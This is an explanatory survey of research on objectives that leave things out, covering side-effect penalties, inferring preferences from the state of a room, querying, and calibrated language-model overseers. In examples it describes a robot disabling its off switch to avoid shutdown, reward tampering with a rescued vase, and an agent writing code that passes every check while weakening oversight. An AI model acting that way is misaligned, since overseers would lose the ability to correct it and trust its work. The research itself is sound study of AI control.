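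"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in simulated grid worlds, with no lava in training and 5% lava in testing. When the robot had a feature for lava, it reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw numbers for each square and no lava feature. It still avoided the lava, because many reward functions that fit the training data would penalise the unfamiliar numbers. It did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The training behaviour then depended on labels that are not a simple weighted sum of the raw numbers, which made it harder for the robot to infer which weights fitted that behaviour and how uncertain to be about them.

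These tests had no human designers, because the researchers generated the faulty objectives themselves. The researchers also point out that a robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as firmly as bad ones. They don't expect the method to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the robot's set of possible true rewards need not match the set of rewards a designer can write, so the robot can consider features that Alice never lists. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (2018) describes an agent that similarly plans for the worst reward consistent with what it knows, including in places with features absent from training.

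Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, object that inverse reward design assumes the written objective is right for the training environment. If Alice's test room had contained a vase she forgot to mention, and her objective sent the robot through it, the robot would take that as evidence that she didn't mind the vase being broken. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the assumption easier to satisfy. The designer writes a separate objective for each training environment, and the robot infers the common aim, but each objective still has to be right for its own environment.

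### Penalties for side effects

A designer can also penalise the robot for changing the world, whatever the change is. The robot then maximises

task reward − λ × d(s, s′)

where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far apart they are, and λ sets how cautious the robot is. Krakovna and colleagues show that poor choices of d and s′ cause different kinds of bad behaviour.

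One simple choice for d is whether the robot can still get back to the baseline. But once it has broken one vase it can't get back, so breaking a hundred costs no more. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead, which counts how many possible states the robot has put out of reach:

d(s, s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can certainly get from s to x and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.) Suppose a room has three vases and nothing else can change. The room has eight possible states, and the robot can reach all of them while the vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves four states within reach, a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two makes the penalty 0.75, and breaking all three makes it 0.875. Each broken vase adds less to the penalty than the one before, so in this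 example a robot that has already broken several has little reason to spare the next.

The baseline matters as much as the measure.

| Baseline | What the robot compares the world with | Behaviour it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the robot began | Takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the robot had never acted | Saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
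| Stepwise inaction | The world if the robot had skipped its last action | Neither of these |

In small grid worlds, relative reachability with the third baseline avoided all the bad behaviours in the table. However, the robot has to predict delayed effects, since a vase it puts on the belt breaks only later. Doing nothing can also be a bad standard. If a robot is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the robot gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

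The tests also favored the penalties by using, for each one, whichever of eight λ values performed best according to the designer's true preferences. A designer who doesn't know what the objective leaves out can't choose λ this way.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer gives the agent some extra goals, which can be random, and penalises it for changing how well it could achieve them:

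R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

A system can be penalized for actions that change the most reward it could go on to earn for each of a set of extra goals, compared with doing nothing. Breaking a factory's equipment, for example, interferes with many goals, probably including whatever the designer forgot. If abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, this protection would require an enormous number of random goals, but five were enough in one of the grid worlds.

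Attainable utility preservation passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests when the robot planned several steps ahead. The original version of relative reachability failed two, because the robot put the rescued vase back in one and disabled an off switch in the other. Relative reachability penalised only losses of ability, and a robot loses none by avoiding shutdown. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains, so it penalises the robot for staying on when it would otherwise be switched off. This gives the robot a reason to accept shutdown even if its hypothesis space leaves out the person's real objective, unlike the robot in the off-switch game. But a version that looked only one step ahead failed the off-switch test, because each step of delay seemed to change very little. Turner and colleagues also expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with their design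 choices.

Setting λ too high makes the robot too cautious to finish. In these tests, reaching the goal earned 1 and ended the episode, after which the robot could earn nothing for any extra goal. That makes the fraction in the formula 1, so finishing is worth 1 − λ. At λ = 0.67 that is 0.33, but above λ = 1 it is negative and the robot never finishes. A designer who doesn't know what is missing could start with a high λ and lower it until the robot does something useful.

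*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the idea in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that the reward ignored. They used a single extra goal, from a network that compressed the agent's view into one number.

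| Task | Side effects, compared with an ordinary agent | Reward, compared with an ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state generally did well on side effects in the first three tasks, where little moved by itself, but it earned less reward. In the fourth task, it usually earned none. The results for attainable utility preservation are encouraging because nobody told the agent about green patterns. But the agent was tested on the levels it had trained on, and the penalty doesn't prevent serious mistakes during training. Raising the penalty's weight, λ, far enough also made the agent stop moving.

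### What people have left intact

Penalties can't distinguish a broken vase from a change that people would welcome. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that the robot can find evidence of the difference in the room. If someone has been walking around a room for a long time and the vase in the middle is still intact, she has probably been avoiding it.

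Their algorithm considers every past that could have led to the state the robot finds, s₀, and looks for the weights that make this state most likely:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past, s₀ | θ)

Suppose she has crossed the room ten times, and someone who didn't care about the vase would have had a 50% chance of walking through it on each crossing. The probability that the vase survives all ten crossings is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, if she doesn't care, and nearly 100% if she does. An intact vase therefore multiplies the odds that she cares by about 1,000. But if her route never goes near the vase, it survives either way and the odds don't change.

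The researchers combined the inferred preferences with a deliberately incomplete instruction and compared the result with other methods in small grid worlds.

| Situation | Instruction taken literally | Relative reachability | Preferences inferred from the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands in the way | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A moving toy train breaks if the robot steps on it | Fails | Passes | Passes |
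| Apples are in a basket near some trees, and the robot has no instruction to pick more | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| A toy train needs a new battery, which the instruction doesn't mention | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| A vase stands far from the person's usual route | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Relative reachability fails with the battery because using up a battery can't be undone. The inference fails in the last row for the reason given in the example. It succeeded when the robot stopped assuming it knew where the person had started, because the robot then considered routes that would have taken her past the vase.

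Krakovna and colleagues expect this method to interfere with changes that have nothing to do with the robot, because it treats the starting state as the one people want. The toy train example is some evidence against this, since the robot put no weight on where the train was. A robot that found uneaten sushi on a belt might still conclude that the customer wanted it left there.

Shah and colleagues also point out that the algorithm wouldn't infer that people value oxygen in the air, because people didn't put it there. The algorithm also needed hand-made features and a complete model of how the world changes. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced these with learned ones and reproduced particular skills of simulated robots from a single state. That deals with some practical obstacles, but reproducing a skill doesn't test whether a system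 can identify what people want left alone.

### Choosing what to ask about

A robot that can ask a question may not have to choose between recklessness and caution. In the lava example, always crossing gains 4 on average and never crossing gains 0. A robot that knew the weight would cross only when it was 0 or +10, for an average gain of (0 + 4 + 14)/3 = 6. An answer therefore adds 2 to the average gain of the averaging planner, which would otherwise always cross, and 6 to that of the worst-case planner, which would otherwise never cross.

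A household robot could ask about thousands of things, though. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide features into those the robot may change, those it must not change, and those it doesn't know about. The robot leaves the unknown ones alone until it has permission. In their example, a robot has to reach a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route dirties a carpet, two slower ones each involve moving a box and opening a door, and a fourth only involves opening the door. The robot first works out which features it might want to change, depending on the answers it could get. It would never want to move a third box or open another door, so it needn't ask about them.

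Suppose the robot can ask only one question, covering two features. Using invented numbers, say the carpet route is worth 10, moving the first box and opening the door 8, moving the second box and opening the door 7, using the door alone 4, and not reaching the switch 0. Before asking, the robot works out how much it could lose by asking about one pair of features instead of another.

| The robot asks about | Worst case | Maximum regret |
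|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | The first box and the door are fine, but the carpet isn't, so it gets 4 instead of 8 | 4 |
| Carpet and first box | The first box and the door are fine, but the carpet isn't, so it gets 0 instead of 8 | 8 |
| First box and door | Only the carpet is fine, so it gets 0 instead of 10 | 10 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door, and no other pair of questions does better. Zhang and colleagues report that their algorithm finds such questions much faster than a more exhaustive search, and that its questions are better than those from the best heuristic known at the time. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the same researchers consider a robot that knows of no safe plan, and try to minimize the number of questions it must ask to find one or prove that none exists.

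The robot can ask about the carpet only because its model predicts that the carpet will get dirty. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a robot that pushes a box over a rug and whose model does not predict the harm this does. The paper proposes learning from the user's feedback or altering the surroundings, which here could mean rolling up the rug.

### Harm that leaves no trace

The cup arm is a harder test than the vase. If nothing in the arm's description of the world changes with the person's position, none of the methods so far can distinguish a near miss from a safe delivery. The lava experiment, with its 50 raw numbers, shows that the omitted thing doesn't need its own named feature, but it has to affect something the robot measures.

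Suppose a robot arm carrying a hot drink measures its distance from a person, but its objective gives that distance no weight. Relative reachability still gives little or no penalty for swinging the cup past her face, because the arm can move back afterwards and every state is as reachable as before. Attainable utility preservation also penalises easily reversible actions only lightly. Inferring preferences from the state of the room doesn't help either, since a table looks the same the next morning whether or not people kept hot drinks away from one another's faces. The arm wouldn't ask about changing its own position, which it obviously has permission to do, unless someone had listed closeness to her as a separate feature.

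Inverse reward design could work here. If the designer tested the arm at an empty table, the weight on closeness to people stays uncertain, and a worst-case planner that uses an empty table as its reference point will keep the arm away from them. But if someone sat there during testing and the written objective made the arm move the cup past her, the system would infer that she didn't mind.

### Overseers for language-model agents

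Software can also score actions directly, which helps with harm that leaves no trace. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation for agents based on language models. Several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks, give a score qᵢ to each action the agent is considering. The software then picks the action with the highest value of

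U(s, a) − λ Σ|qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own preference and a₀ is a conservative default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do. An overseer that understands why people dislike hot coffee near their faces could object to the near miss even though it leaves every state reachable. But the formula also penalises an action that every overseer considers much better than the default.

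The software adjusts λ as it goes. After each action it records a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and sets

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the rate of harm that the designer will accept and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to α or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that always taking the default is safe enough.

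On a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that the researchers had made adversarial. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward. In both cases the violation rate closely matched the target.

The default can cause the same problem here as on the winding road. If an agent is halfway through moving a company's database, doing nothing may leave the website down. The guarantee also applies only to an average, so it can allow an irreversible disaster if such disasters are rare enough.

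A more serious problem for omitted values is that the software has to observe the loss. Suppose the loss doesn't count maintainability, and a coding agent writes programs that pass every check but that nobody else can maintain. Each program counts as harmless and lowers λ by 0.005. After 200 of them λ has fallen by 1, so even an overseer that objects to the code has less influence than it had at the start.
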